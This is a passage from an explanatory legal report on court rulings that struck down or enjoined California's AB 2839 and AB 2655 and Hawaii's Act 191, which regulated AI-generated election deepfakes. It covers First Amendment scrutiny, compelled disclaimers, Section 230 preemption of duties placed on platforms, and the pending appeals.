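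The order stopped California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and secretary of state, Shirley Weber, from enforcing AB 2839, and its protection was not limited to Kohls. It left in force only the rule on spoken disclosures in audio-only messages. Neither side had specifically discussed that rule, but Mendez thought a few short announcements were reasonable on their face.

It is hard to see how California could have enforced the surviving rule. The statute made the spoken disclosure a condition for exemption from the ban. With the ban itself blocked, a person who left out the disclosure would not have violated any other provision that the state could enforce, so the surviving rule did not mean that California could still punish unlabelled robocalls under AB 2839.

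California did not appeal the preliminary injunction. The court combined Kohls's case with three others, and the Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who writes about politics online, joined the challenge to AB 2839 as plaintiffs. In March 2025, both sides asked for summary judgment.

### Which speech and which speakers the law singled out

Mendez had concentrated on satire in 2024. In California's main brief for the second round, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025), the Attorney General of California replied that AB 2839 rarely applied to satire, because a reasonable person would not take a clip of Donald Trump's face on Superman's body, or of Newsom stepping onto the moon, for an authentic record. The state argued that the law covered deliberately falsified media, which the government could judge without settling any political dispute about what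 was true.

Mendez rejected the defence on 29 August 2025 in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 797 F. Supp. 3d 1177). Both sides agreed that the law was content-based, since it applied to speech about candidates, officials and voting. They also agreed that it had to survive at least strict scrutiny.

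The judge also found that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint. It penalised deepfakes that were likely to hurt a candidate but not those likely to help one, and deepfakes that undermined confidence in an election result but not those that increased it.

California had presented these limits as a strength, arguing in its brief that the legislature had chosen only the content that posed the greatest threat to elections. Requiring harm makes any state's law look more like defamation law, which the First Amendment permits, but it may also make the law viewpoint-based. Courts do not usually treat defamation law as viewpoint discrimination, even though it too covers only damaging statements. Mendez distinguished AB 2839 because it went well beyond defamation.

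The judge also found that the law discriminated between speakers. Broadcasters could show deceptive content with a disclaimer, and candidates could post labelled deepfakes of themselves, but he described other speakers, such as the plaintiffs, as "categorically barred". This overstated the ban, because satirists could also post with a label. But the law did treat someone like the activist with the fake confession differently, because no label would have made her video lawful.

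### Was it just defamation and fraud under another name?

The state next argued that AB 2839 mostly covered speech that the First Amendment does not protect. The law's malice requirement matched the one for defamation of public figures. The law also covered deepfakes meant to trick people into voting for someone, which California's Attorney General compared to fraud. The state added in its brief that a candidate who circulated a fake to damage an opponent would gain something of value, namely votes. It relied on *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden*, a Ninth Circuit decision that upheld parts of an Idaho law against lying to get a farm's records or a job there.

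Mendez compared the statute with each category and found that it was broader. A fraud claim requires proof that someone relied on the lie and suffered an injury, but AB 2839 required neither. Defamation requires damage to reputation, while AB 2839 also covered damage to electoral prospects. He wrote that an intent to deceive was not enough by itself, because *Alvarez* protects even some knowing falsehoods.

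Mendez thought the most important difference between AB 2839 and defamation law was who could sue. A defamation plaintiff is the person whose reputation suffered, but almost anyone who had seen the video could sue under AB 2839, even if the defendant had merely reposted it. Mendez feared that people would use malicious lawsuits to frighten speakers, the same problem Ohio's complaint process had caused. He also quoted EPIC's concession that the law "sweeps more broadly" than older rules against impersonation and the misuse of a person's likeness.

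The malice requirement protected speakers from liability if they honestly believed a video was genuine, and the state was right that this matched the standard in *Sullivan*. But it did not help the plaintiffs, who, like all satirists, knew their videos were fabricated.

### The search for a less restrictive law

California met the first half of the strict scrutiny test because Mendez accepted the evidence that deepfakes were a danger to elections. He cited the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire and research, described by the state's expert, on how deepfakes can affect voters' choices and their trust in results. Minnesota, by contrast, had lost its case on ballot-question lies partly because it failed to prove that the problem was real.

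The state lost on the second half of the test, whether less restrictive means would work. It had argued in its brief that they would not. Its expert described deepfakes as "sticky", meaning they continue to influence people who know they are fake. They can spread faster than corrections, and through encrypted messages and private groups where officials cannot see or reply to them. The state also pointed out that defamation law does not address a fake that damages confidence in an election without harming anyone's reputation.

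The plaintiffs responded with an expert of their own, John Ayers. He testified that Community Notes, a feature of X through which users add corrections to posts, and Grok, X's chatbot, were already checking facts on a large scale. Mendez held that California had not shown that such alternatives would fail. He also listed several ways in which the legislature could have written a narrower law or avoided one:

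- cover only false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation
- cover only checkable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote
- allow only candidates who were actually harmed by unprotected false speech to sue
- pay for public education about AI, or set up committees to combat deceptive election content

None of these alternatives would do everything that AB 2839 was meant to do. A rule about polling dates would not apply to a faked bribery confession, Community Notes cannot correct a video that circulates in a private chat, and a public education campaign will not reach every voter. But under the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *McCullen v. Coakley*, which Mendez applied, the state had to show that the alternatives would fail, not just that its own approach was easier. He saw no sign that California had seriously explored other measures before turning to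 what he called "complete censorship".

The two experts disagreed about whether corrections work, and such a disagreement can be a reason to hold a trial. But both sides had asked for a ruling without one, and California had told the judge that no material facts were in dispute. The result is therefore better evidence of what the state failed to prove than of how well fact-checking works against deepfakes.

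### The valid uses that could not save it

California also argued that Mendez could not strike down the whole law solely because of its effect on parody. In a facial challenge, a court must compare a law's constitutional and unconstitutional applications. The state's brief gave some good examples of constitutional ones, including defamatory deepfakes, foreign interference and robocalls that tell people not to vote. The legislature's findings in AB 2839 described a fake image of a candidate accepting a bribe, which is close to the activist's video.

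Mendez accepted that AB 2839 had some valid uses but did not think they could save it. He relied on *Iancu v. Brunetti*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision that struck down a federal ban on registering "immoral" or "scandalous" trademarks. He read it to mean that a law that discriminates between ideas on its face does so every time the government applies it. He added that the unconstitutional applications would outweigh the constitutional ones in any case, but said little about how he compared them.

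The finding of viewpoint discrimination is therefore especially important to the facial ruling. A state whose law applied equally to flattering and damaging deepfakes would have a better argument for a full comparison, but the law would also restrict more speech, making narrow tailoring harder to show.

### Whether the plaintiffs' own videos were covered

The plaintiffs also brought an as-applied challenge. California replied that this challenge should fail because their work was parody and so fell outside the ban.

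Mendez disagreed. Kohls and the Bee had made fake ads with AI-generated voices of politicians including Harris, Newsom and Senator Elizabeth Warren, and ordinary people had mistaken some of their work for real. The state had also undermined its own position by telling the court in 2024 that a voter who came across the Harris video could have concluded it was real.

Mendez did not fully answer the state's argument on this point. The state borrowed a rule from defamation law, under which the test is whether a hypothetical reasonable reader could be misled, not whether some actual readers were. AB 2839 used the same standard, but when Mendez explained why the law covered the plaintiffs' videos, he shortened its definition and left out the words "to a reasonable person". He wrote that content only had to seem authentic "in some respect", which is a broader reading than the full text suggests.

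Even so, a satirist could not safely have relied on the state's narrower reading, because people often fail to recognise jokes. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, the fact-checking site Snopes consulted 15 sources about a Bee article headlined "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" before concluding that it had no basis in fact. AB 2839 would not have applied to that written article, but satire is easier to mistake for fact when it uses a realistic voice clone.

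### The label that would "kill the joke"

In borderline cases, a satirist worried about liability under California's law could add the label and be safe. California's Attorney General presented this as extra protection for satire and asked Mendez to judge it under "exacting scrutiny", the more lenient test courts use for campaign finance disclosure rules. Under that test, a rule must be narrowly tailored to an important interest but need not be the least restrictive option.

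The Harris video gave the state a good argument for requiring an on-screen label. Kohls had put the word "parody" in his title, but Musk shared the video without mentioning that it was a parody or had been altered, so people who saw only Musk's post got no warning. A label inside the video would have stayed with it when it was shared. The state also argued that a label would do little harm to a parody, since the audience is supposed to realise that it is one.

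Mendez did not discuss Musk's post. He held that the label was compelled speech, because anyone who made political satire with AI would feel forced to include the label to avoid a lawsuit. He refused to treat the label like a campaign finance disclosure, partly because satire is creative work and the speaker should decide how to present it. In his view, even a purely factual disclosure has to survive strict scrutiny if the speech is not commercial.

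Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer would "kill the joke". The most concrete problem was again the label's size, since AB 2839 could require one that took up the whole screen. He cited a Ninth Circuit decision that rejected a San Francisco health warning because it would have taken up 20% of an advertisement.

The label requirement was even harder to defend because AB 2655, a companion law Newsom signed the same day, exempted satire and parody without requiring a label. It is not obvious why California needed to make satirists label their work under one statute when the other allowed the same work to stay on the largest platforms unlabelled.

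### Why the law was too vague

In 2025 Mendez held that AB 2839 was too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth Amendment, an issue the preliminary ruling had not addressed. He objected mainly to the phrases about harm to "electoral prospects" and undermining "confidence" in a result. He gave the example of a satirical AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders and an amnesty for undocumented immigrants. The video might please the candidate's base and repel other voters, so whether it harms the candidate depends on who watches it, which a speaker cannot know in advance.

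California's defence did not really address this problem of how a speaker can tell which materially deceptive videos are likely to cost a candidate votes. The state argued that people know whether they have digitally altered a video, and that the knowledge and malice requirements protect anyone who makes an honest mistake. Courts already decide what a reasonable person would take literally in defamation cases. These points help to explain only which videos count as materially deceptive.

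The state had also struggled to say whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the best-known example. Newsom had announced that he was making the video illegal. California's lawyers said in 2024 that a voter could have thought it was real, and in 2025 that parody was generally outside the law. When Mendez asked at the hearing on 5 August 2025 whether the law covered the video, the state's lawyer would not take a position. According to X Corp., the lawyer said only that one could argue it either way. Mendez treated this as strong evidence that an ordinary speaker could not tell what the law covered.

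### Why nothing could be saved

AB 2839 included a severability clause, which is meant to keep the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down part of it. Under California law, a court can keep the rest only if it is coherent and complete on its own, and constitutional.

The state proposed removing the font-size rule and keeping the rest of the labeling requirement for satire. Mendez refused because, with the ban gone, satirists would have had to label their videos while people who made serious deepfakes to deceive voters would not. California had not shown any special reason to label satire.

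He also changed his mind about the spoken disclosure requirement for audio, the one provision he had not blocked in 2024. It was part of the exemption for candidates who make deepfakes of themselves, so he now treated it as another rule that singled out particular speakers. He found all of AB 2839 unconstitutional.

The judge's reasoning did not rule out every label. He objected that the remaining provisions would apply only to certain speakers rather than to everyone who distributed deceptive media. A general disclaimer requirement would avoid that objection, but it would still have to survive strict scrutiny, which he held applies to compelled labels on political speech.

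### Whom the injunction protects, and whether California appealed

The final order is narrower than the reasoning behind it. It permanently bars Bonta, Weber and people acting with them from enforcing AB 2839 "against the named Plaintiffs", who are Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert. It does not cover X Corp. and Rumble because their lawsuits concerned only AB 2655. The preliminary injunction had no such limit, and Mendez did not explain the change.

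The order also does not directly bind the people most likely to use the law. AB 2839 let candidates, committees and ordinary viewers sue, and none of them were defendants in the case. If one of them sued Kohls over a video, Kohls would probably have to raise the First Amendment as a defence and ask the judge in that case to follow Mendez's ruling.

California does not appear to have appealed the summary judgment on AB 2839. In a brief filed with the Ninth Circuit in March 2026, Alliance Defending Freedom called it "a decision California didn't appeal". That is the plaintiffs' statement, but the other filings are consistent with it. The state did appeal in the same consolidated litigation on 19 September 2025, three weeks after the ruling, but that appeal appears to concern AB 2655. In their briefs, the plaintiffs respond to the state's arguments about AB 2655 and Section 230, and X Corp.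 quotes the state's opening brief as a defence of AB 2655. No appeals court has therefore reviewed Mendez's reasons for striking down AB 2839, though the plaintiffs are using them to argue against AB 2655.

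## Can a state make online platforms remove or label election deepfakes?

A state probably can't make platforms remove or label deepfakes that users post, because a federal statute, Section 230, protects the platforms. California's AB 2655 placed duties on the companies that host deepfakes instead of the people who make them. In August 2025 Judge Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrides the California law. He did not decide whether the First Amendment also forbids it, and California's appeal to the Ninth Circuit appears to be still pending as of December 2026.

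### What AB 2655 required

The law applied to websites, apps, search engines, advertising networks and social media services with at least a million California users in the previous twelve months. X and Rumble qualified. Truth Social and Parler were too small, according to Alliance Defending Freedom. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) describes three main duties under the law.

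| Duty | What the platform had to do | Deadline | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Give California residents an easy way to report deepfakes, and tell each person what it had done about the report | 36 hours after the report | The same as for removal and labelling |
| Removal | Take down a reported deepfake if it was likely to damage a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, or to make voters wrongly doubt a result | 72 hours after the report | From 120 days before an election to election day, or to 60 days afterwards for deepfakes of elections officials |
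| Labelling | Mark a reported deepfake as manipulated, with a link to an explanation | 72 hours after the report | From six months before an election to election day, or to 60 days afterwards for some material |

The labelling duty covered deepfakes posted too early for the removal rule to apply, and some deceptive election advertisements outside that rule. Platforms had to remove or label material only if they knew that it met the law's conditions or recklessly disregarded that fact. After removing a deepfake, a platform also had to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find and remove identical or substantially similar copies.

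AB 2655 exempted satire and parody but did not define them. It also exempted online newspapers and broadcasters if they disclosed that the material was deceptive, and it let candidates post labelled deepfakes of themselves. The law defined "candidate" as someone running for president, vice president, Congress or state office, so the removal rule would not usually have covered a deepfake of someone running for mayor.

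Under AB 2655, any California resident could report a deepfake, but fewer people could sue. A candidate, elected official or elections official who had reported one could sue if the platform missed a deadline or they disagreed with its response. The attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys could also sue. These plaintiffs could seek a court order but not damages, and courts had to give their cases priority. The law did not let anyone sue a platform for removing or labelling too much.

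AB 2655 offered candidates little help against a fake released the night before an election. Suppose the state senate candidate from the earlier example is running in California, and someone reports the fake confession at noon on 14 October 2026. The platform would have had to reply by the end of 15 October and remove the video by noon on 17 October, well before the election. But if the activist posted it at 9 p.m. on 2 November and someone reported it at once, the 72-hour deadline for removal would have fallen two days after the vote. The statute required platforms to remove a video immediately once they determined that it was covered, but if the platform did not reply, the candidate could not have sued until 9 a.m. on 4 November, the day after the election.

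### How Section 230 works

Congress passed Section 230 partly because court decisions had discouraged online services from moderating what users posted. Services that voluntarily removed some offensive posts became liable for others they missed, according to the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). A service could avoid that risk by removing nothing. Congress wanted services to be able to moderate without becoming liable as publishers for everything they left online.

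The main provision, Section 230(c)(1), forbids treating a provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A newspaper that prints a defamatory letter can be liable for it, but a platform that hosts the same letter as a user's post generally can't be. Section 230(c)(2)(B) also protects a service from liability for giving people technical tools to restrict objectionable material.

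These protections bind states because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption). Section 230(e)(3) allows states to enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230 but bars lawsuits and liability under inconsistent ones. Congress made exceptions for some areas of law, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, but not for elections.

In the Ninth Circuit, a platform that relies on Section 230's main provision must show that it provides an online service, that the state-law claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information comes from someone else. In the dispute over AB 2655, the parties contested only the second requirement.

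### Why Section 230 decided the case

California legislators expected this problem. The first version of the bill included a sentence leaving platforms' rights and immunities under Section 230 unchanged, but legislators deleted it five weeks later. In its report, the Senate Judiciary Committee predicted a challenge under Section 230 and acknowledged that the bill could make platforms liable for failing to block users' posts.

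Mendez announced his decision at the hearing on 5 August 2025. He found that removing posts is a normal part of a publisher's work, so penalising a platform for leaving a post up treats the platform as the publisher. He compared adding a label to editing, because it changes how a post appears. He held that Section 230 also preempted the reporting duty, because that duty existed to support the removal and labelling duties.

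The ruling is easiest to defend on removal, because the Ninth Circuit has repeatedly described taking down users' posts as something publishers do. Labels are a closer question, because one test the court has used is whether a platform could perform the duty without changing what its users posted. California could argue that a notice beside a video doesn't change the video. But a required notice would be the platform's own speech, so a state that won this point would still face the objection that it was compelling speech.

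Mendez also held that the reporting duty violated Section 230(c)(2)(B), because a platform that built a reporting tool could be sued if officials found the tool inadequate. This reasoning is less convincing, because that provision protects a service from liability for "any action taken" to provide such tools, whereas AB 2655 mainly penalised a failure to provide them. The judgment did not depend on this point, because Mendez had already found that Section 230's main provision preempted the reporting duty.

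The practical burden on platforms helped persuade Mendez to issue a permanent injunction. X told the court that its users publish roughly 170 billion posts a year, and Rumble said that its users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, which its staff review by hand. Mendez found that at least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 election cycle and that platforms could not be expected to know everything they had said. That figure is too high for candidates alone, because X's own breakdown includes 539 county and city clerks, whom the statute treats as elections officials. But the law also covered deepfakes of elections officials, so a platform would have needed to know about the clerks too.

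Some videos would have been difficult to classify even with good information about the candidate. In August 2024 an account supporting Kamala Harris posted a five-second clip of JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, saying that "sometimes the shoe fits" when Democrats call Republicans anti-union. The clip used his real words but changed their meaning by ending just before he said that this did not apply to him or Donald Trump. AB 2655 would have given a platform 72 hours to decide whether the clip was materially deceptive, and it allowed lawsuits only over leaving too much online.

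### Why the First Amendment claims remained undecided

Mendez entered judgment on 20 August 2025. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) declares that applying the law to any provider of an online service would violate Section 230. The injunction bars the attorney general and the secretary of state from enforcing AB 2655 only against X and Rumble.

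Both companies also argued that the law violated the First Amendment and was unconstitutionally vague. Mendez wrote that he would not decide those claims "at this time", because the Section 230 ruling already gave the companies the order they wanted. Courts usually avoid constitutional questions when they can settle a case under a statute.

The legal ground for the AB 2655 ruling matters because Congress could amend Section 230 to let states regulate election deepfakes on platforms, but neither Congress nor a state can override the First Amendment with an ordinary law. The ruling does not address whether a state may punish the people who make deepfakes.

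Christopher Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who publish on platforms but do not run them, challenged AB 2655 on constitutional grounds alone. They feared that platforms would take down their posts. Rickert said that the law had deterred her from reposting the Harris parody and from sharing AI-generated images of Trump running from the police.

After the judgment for X and Rumble, California agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service provider that Section 230 covers. The law restricted the creators' posts only through duties on platforms, so the agreement removed the immediate threat to the creators. They and the state told Mendez that he no longer needed to decide the constitutional claims, and on 28 August he approved the agreement without doing so.

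The agreement protects more companies than the injunction because it also covers services that never sued, such as YouTube and Facebook. But it binds only the state officials who were defendants, not candidates who might sue YouTube under AB 2655. YouTube could cite Mendez's reasoning in its defence against such a suit.

### California's appeal

California appealed in September 2025 in *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, No. 25-6138. MediaPost's *California To Court* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate AB 2655, arguing that Section 230 does not stop states from requiring platforms to remove certain material. The state accepts that X and Rumble provide online services and that users supply the content, and disputes only that the law treats the companies as publishers.

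California mainly argues that publishers make editorial choices, whereas AB 2655 leaves platforms no choice but to remove or label any reported deepfake that meets the statutory conditions. X Corp. responds that Section 230 prevents exactly this kind of liability for making the wrong editorial choice. It argues that, under the state's theory, a legislature could order platforms to delete any category of speech and avoid Section 230 by making the order mandatory. X also points out that platforms would still have to judge whether each video met the conditions.

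California also argues that Section 230 protects platforms from having to monitor users' posts, and that AB 2655 lets them wait for reports. X answers that earlier Ninth Circuit decisions also protect choices about removing and editing posts, and that the rule on copies did require monitoring. That rule is ambiguous because it told platforms to "identify" copies but also to remove them "upon discovering or being alerted to" them. X's argument about removal does not depend on how the court reads that rule.

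Third, the state argues that a platform sued under AB 2655 would be liable for disobeying a statute, not for publishing. This is hard to reconcile with Ninth Circuit decisions that have applied Section 230 to claims under statutes, including California's unfair competition law. Every statute creates a duty to obey it, so the argument would leave Section 230 with little effect on state legislation.

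California can more plausibly argue that AB 2655 treats platforms as distributors, like bookshops, instead of publishers. Traditional defamation law can hold distributors liable for selling material they knew or had reason to know was defamatory. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have held that Section 230 protects distributors too, but X acknowledges that the Ninth Circuit has not decided it. X also argues that AB 2655 cannot be a distributor law because it covers platforms that are merely reckless, but this argument is weak because distributor liability has never required actual knowledge in every case. A stronger answer is that the state is still asking a court to penalise a platform for not removing someone else's post, which the Ninth Circuit has treated as publishing.

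The court has allowed some claims that do not require a platform to remove posts. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), it let a woman sue a networking website for failing to warn her about a danger to its users, because the site could have warned her without changing anyone's post. AB 2655 mainly required platforms to take posts down, so this decision does little to help California.

### The alternative First Amendment argument

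Rumble, the Babylon Bee, Kohls and Rickert ask the Ninth Circuit to uphold the judgment on First Amendment grounds if it disagrees with Mendez about Section 230. An appeals court can affirm for a reason the lower court did not use. X joined that request but did not argue the point in detail.

They repeat some of the arguments made against AB 2839, saying that AB 2655 is content-based, viewpoint-discriminatory and vague, and that less restrictive laws already exist. They add that California has not shown that the deepfakes it targeted deceived any voter.

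Platforms can also raise their own First Amendment objections. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a company's choices about which posts to carry in a curated feed can be protected expression. Rumble relies on this to argue that forced removal interferes with its speech. It also objects to the labeling requirement because it does not label users' posts and does not want to appear to take a position on them. Alliance Defending Freedom adds that the law makes platforms likely to remove lawful posts, since removing a post is safer than defending a lawsuit over it.

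AB 2655 is easier to defend than AB 2839 in some respects. It exempted satire without requiring a label, did not let every viewer sue, and did not provide for damages. But it required platforms to take down serious political speech within days, before any court had ruled it unlawful. Mendez's ruling on AB 2839 suggests he would probably have rejected AB 2655 under the First Amendment as well.

If the Ninth Circuit affirms on Section 230 grounds, it won't need to decide the First Amendment argument. If it rejects the Section 230 ruling, it could decide that argument itself or send the case back to Mendez. A First Amendment ruling could bind federal district judges in later deepfake cases in California, Hawaii and Montana, including cases that don't involve platforms.

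No party or news outlet appears to have announced a decision by early December 2026. The timeline in Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* listed no appellate ruling as of July. It also says Mendez found both California laws unconstitutional, but on AB 2655 he ruled only that Section 230 preempted it.

### Does the Meta ruling change the appeal?

On 10 August 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel decided a different Section 230 dispute, over claims that Facebook and Instagram are addictive and harm children. A district judge had refused to dismiss some of those claims, and Meta, which owns both services, appealed immediately. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the panel that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give a company immunity from being sued, so Meta had to wait for a final judgment before appealing.

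This does not prevent the Ninth Circuit from hearing the AB 2655 appeal, because California is appealing after a final judgment. The panel did not decide whether a duty to remove or label deepfakes treats a platform as a publisher, or whether a platform may bring a pre-enforcement suit based on Section 230.

Some of Nguyen's reasoning could still help X and Rumble. The Ninth Circuit described Section 230(e)(3) as a preemption provision and suggested that its ban on bringing a "cause of action" may cover suits for court orders as well as damages. AB 2655 allowed only court orders, so X and Rumble could cite that reading against any claim that Section 230 protects only against financial liability. California denies that AB 2655 required platforms to monitor users' posts, so it could quote the opinion's statement that Section 230 bars duties to do so.

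The decision will matter more to a platform sued over a particular deepfake. If the trial judge refuses to dismiss the case under Section 230, the platform will usually have to keep litigating before it can appeal. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticises this result in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. Cope argues that it conflicts with *Roommates.com*, a 2008 decision in which a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit said that Section 230 should protect websites from "costly and protracted legal battles". *Nguyen* cited *Roommates.com* several times but did not discuss that passage. The cost of a long case could lead a small platform to remove a disputed video even if it would eventually win.

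### Why X has not won in Minnesota

X has made a similar Section 230 argument against Minnesota's ban in *X Corp. v. Ellison* but has not received a ruling on its merits. In July 2025, the district court paused X's constitutional claims pending the appeal in *Kohls v. Ellison*, the other challenge to the ban, but let X pursue its Section 230 claim, Internet Cases reported.

In December 2025, the judge ruled that X lacked standing for that claim. Minnesota's statute requires intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X had not shown that it spreads deepfakes with that intent. It therefore could not establish a credible threat that the state would enforce the ban against it.

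X did not have this standing problem in California because AB 2655 expressly imposed duties on large platforms. Minnesota's law imposes no separate duties on them, so the more X presents itself as a neutral host for other people's posts, the less likely it is to fall within the statute. Claiming an intent to influence elections would help X with standing but would make it look more like a political speaker.

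Minnesota has also asked the judge to dismiss X's amended complaint, and no ruling appears to have been announced by early December 2026. Even if X loses on standing, it could still raise Section 230 as a defence to a prosecution by Minnesota. Section 230's exception for criminal law covers federal crimes, and the only state prosecutions that Congress specifically exempted concern sex trafficking.

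### Who can still be liable

Section 230 does not protect the activist who made the fake bribery confession, because the video is her own content, not information that someone else provided. The candidate can sue her for defamation, and a state can enforce a deepfake law against her if that law is constitutional. Her responsibility does not end or pass to X when she posts the video there.

Section 230(c)(1) protects users as well as companies, so it may protect a supporter who only reposts the activist's video. The supporter could still be liable for a false caption they wrote, such as a claim to have witnessed the bribe. People penalised under state laws for carelessly forwarding deepfakes may therefore have a Section 230 defence as well as a First Amendment one.

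A platform can also lose protection by helping to create the content. Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of that information. If a platform's own AI tool generated the fake confession from the activist's instructions, the candidate could argue that the company helped create it. That question does not arise in the challenge to AB 2655, because the law covered material that users posted.

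The exception for intellectual property might give the candidate another legal option in states that treat a person's face or voice like property, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception covers those state-law rights. The Ninth Circuit has limited it to federal intellectual property.

Platforms can still remove or label election deepfakes under their own rules, and Section 230 was meant to encourage them to do so. If a platform refuses, the candidate has to pursue the person who posted the video. That may be possible if the poster uses their real name and lives in the state. It is much harder if the account is anonymous or its owner is abroad, and a court order will not help before election day if nobody can find that person.

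## Why did Hawaii's law fall even though it allowed labelled deepfakes?

Hawaii's Act 191 let anyone distribute an election deepfake with a disclaimer, whereas California's AB 2839 accepted labels only on satire and on candidates' deepfakes of themselves. Shanlyn Park, a federal district judge in Honolulu, still struck down Hawaii's Act on 30 January 2026 in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*. She held that requiring a disclaimer itself restricted speech, and that the state had not shown why fact-checking, public education and existing laws would be inadequate.

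### What Act 191 restricted

Governor Josh Green signed the law in July 2024. Hawaii State Legislature's *Act 191* (2024) defined "materially deceptive media" as an advertisement that showed a person saying or doing something they had not, was realistic enough to convince a reasonable viewer or listener, and was made with AI or other "digital technology". "Advertisement" meant almost any communication that identified a candidate or ballot question and took a side, so an unpaid post or a text message to a friend could qualify.

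The law barred anyone from recklessly distributing such media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing how people voted. The ban applied in even-numbered years, from the first working day of February until the general election. The state did not have to prove that the media had lost a candidate any votes.

Hawaii's law allowed the same material if it carried a disclaimer. The disclaimer had to state that the media had been manipulated by technical means and that the events shown did not happen. In images and videos, its text had to be at least as large as any other text, and in videos it had to stay on screen throughout. Audio had to include a spoken disclaimer at the beginning and end. Anyone who altered an existing recording or picture also had to cite the original.

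The Act exempted broadcasters, cable operators and satellite providers that had not helped create the deepfake. It also exempted developers of AI tools and online services carrying other people's content, unless the service knew the content was deceptive and intended to deceive a Hawaii resident. It had no exemption for satire.

A first offence could bring up to 30 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a second could bring up to a year in jail and a $2,000 fine, according to The Federalist's *In a Big Win for Free Speech, Judge Blocks Hawaii Law Censoring* (2026). Distributing a deepfake with intent to cause violence was a felony. The person depicted could sue for damages, and so could any organisation representing voters likely to be deceived. Candidates and several public officials could seek court orders.

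The recklessness standard came from Hawaii's Department of the Attorney General. An earlier version of the bill covered people who knew, or reasonably should have known, that their media would harm a candidate or change votes "by deceiving the electors". The department told a House committee that such knowledge would be hard to prove beyond a reasonable doubt, and proposed "reckless disregard of the risk" instead (*Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General*, 2024).

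The department also recommended deleting the words about deceiving electors, which it thought redundant because the definition already required realistic media. The definition required that a reasonable viewer would be fooled, but the deleted words also required the harm to come from the deception. Keeping them would have given a better defence to a satirist who expected the audience to get the joke. The state public defender's office opposed the bill at the same hearing, warning of First Amendment problems and "costly legal bills".

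### The images Dawn O'Brien wanted to post

The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Honolulu resident who posts about politics and religion, sued on 4 June 2025. The Bee had about 10,000 monthly readers in Hawaii, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Verified Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). It had already mocked the state's politicians. In one article, Senator Mazie Hirono wants to weigh a Supreme Court nominee against a duck to see whether the nominee is a witch. The Bee planned similar digitally made satire about candidates on the Hawaii ballot.

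O'Brien's plans were more specific. She opposed Green's re-election and wanted to share an AI-generated image of Donald Trump endorsing Green, a Democrat. Other images would show Green holding a sign reading "Free speech is cancelled" or "Satire and parody require labels". She was unwilling to add a disclaimer, so she said she would not post the images while the law was in force.

Hawaii argued that neither plaintiff had standing because Act 191 did not cover their speech. It said an "advertisement" had to be an unmistakable appeal to vote for or against someone, and that no reasonable viewer would take satire for fact. Park rejected both arguments in the *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2026). The Ninth Circuit had already found the definition of "advertisement" clear without reading it that narrowly. The state's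 lawyer had also conceded at the hearing that O'Brien's images, taken alone, could arguably be advertisements.

On satire, Park noted that people had mistaken the Bee's articles for news and that O'Brien's images looked "remarkably like" Green. Even a perfect imitation of the governor can be recognizable as satire if he is holding a sign that no reasonable viewer would expect him to hold. But to establish standing, the plaintiffs needed to show only that the statute arguably covered their speech. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Plaintiffs’ Combined Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) also pointed out that the legislature had left out an exemption for parody and satire that the Motion Picture Association requested.

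The plaintiffs also had to show a credible threat of enforcement. Park found one because officials had never promised not to enforce the law against them, and because candidates and voter groups could seek a court order by showing only that injury or deception was likely. Hawaii argued that O'Brien faced no threat because she planned to censor herself. Park responded that self-censorship is often the injury that a pre-enforcement suit addresses.

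### A law that covered flattering deepfakes too

Hawaii admitted that Act 191 regulated speech by subject. Park added that the Act treated speakers differently, because it exempted broadcasters and some other companies but not O'Brien. She therefore applied strict scrutiny. She refused to treat the Act as a kind of defamation or fraud law, because those laws usually require actual harm and Act 191 required only a risk of it.

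The plaintiffs also called the law viewpoint discrimination, and Park was more cautious about this claim than Judge Mendez had been about AB 2839. California's law covered only deepfakes of candidates that were likely to hurt them, while Act 191 covered any that might change votes, including a fake video of a candidate pulling a child out of a river. Park found no viewpoint discrimination in the Act's text, but thought it likely "in effect", because nobody sues over a deepfake that helps them. That reasoning leaves out the candidate's opponent, who could lose votes because of the rescue video and had a right to sue under the Act.

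Mendez had not fully compared AB 2839's valid and invalid applications because he found that the law discriminated by viewpoint. Park was unsure whether she could skip that comparison in a facial challenge to a law that discriminated only by content and speaker, so she made it "in an abundance of caution".

Park found the Act's scope too wide. The state's lawyer conceded that it covered a private message seen by one person, and the statute did not define "digital technology". The plaintiffs overstated the law's reach when they claimed that the term could include any alteration of an image, however minor, since brightening a photograph does not make someone appear to say or do something they didn't. Park still concluded that the unconstitutional applications outweighed the constitutional ones, though she did not estimate how common each kind would be.

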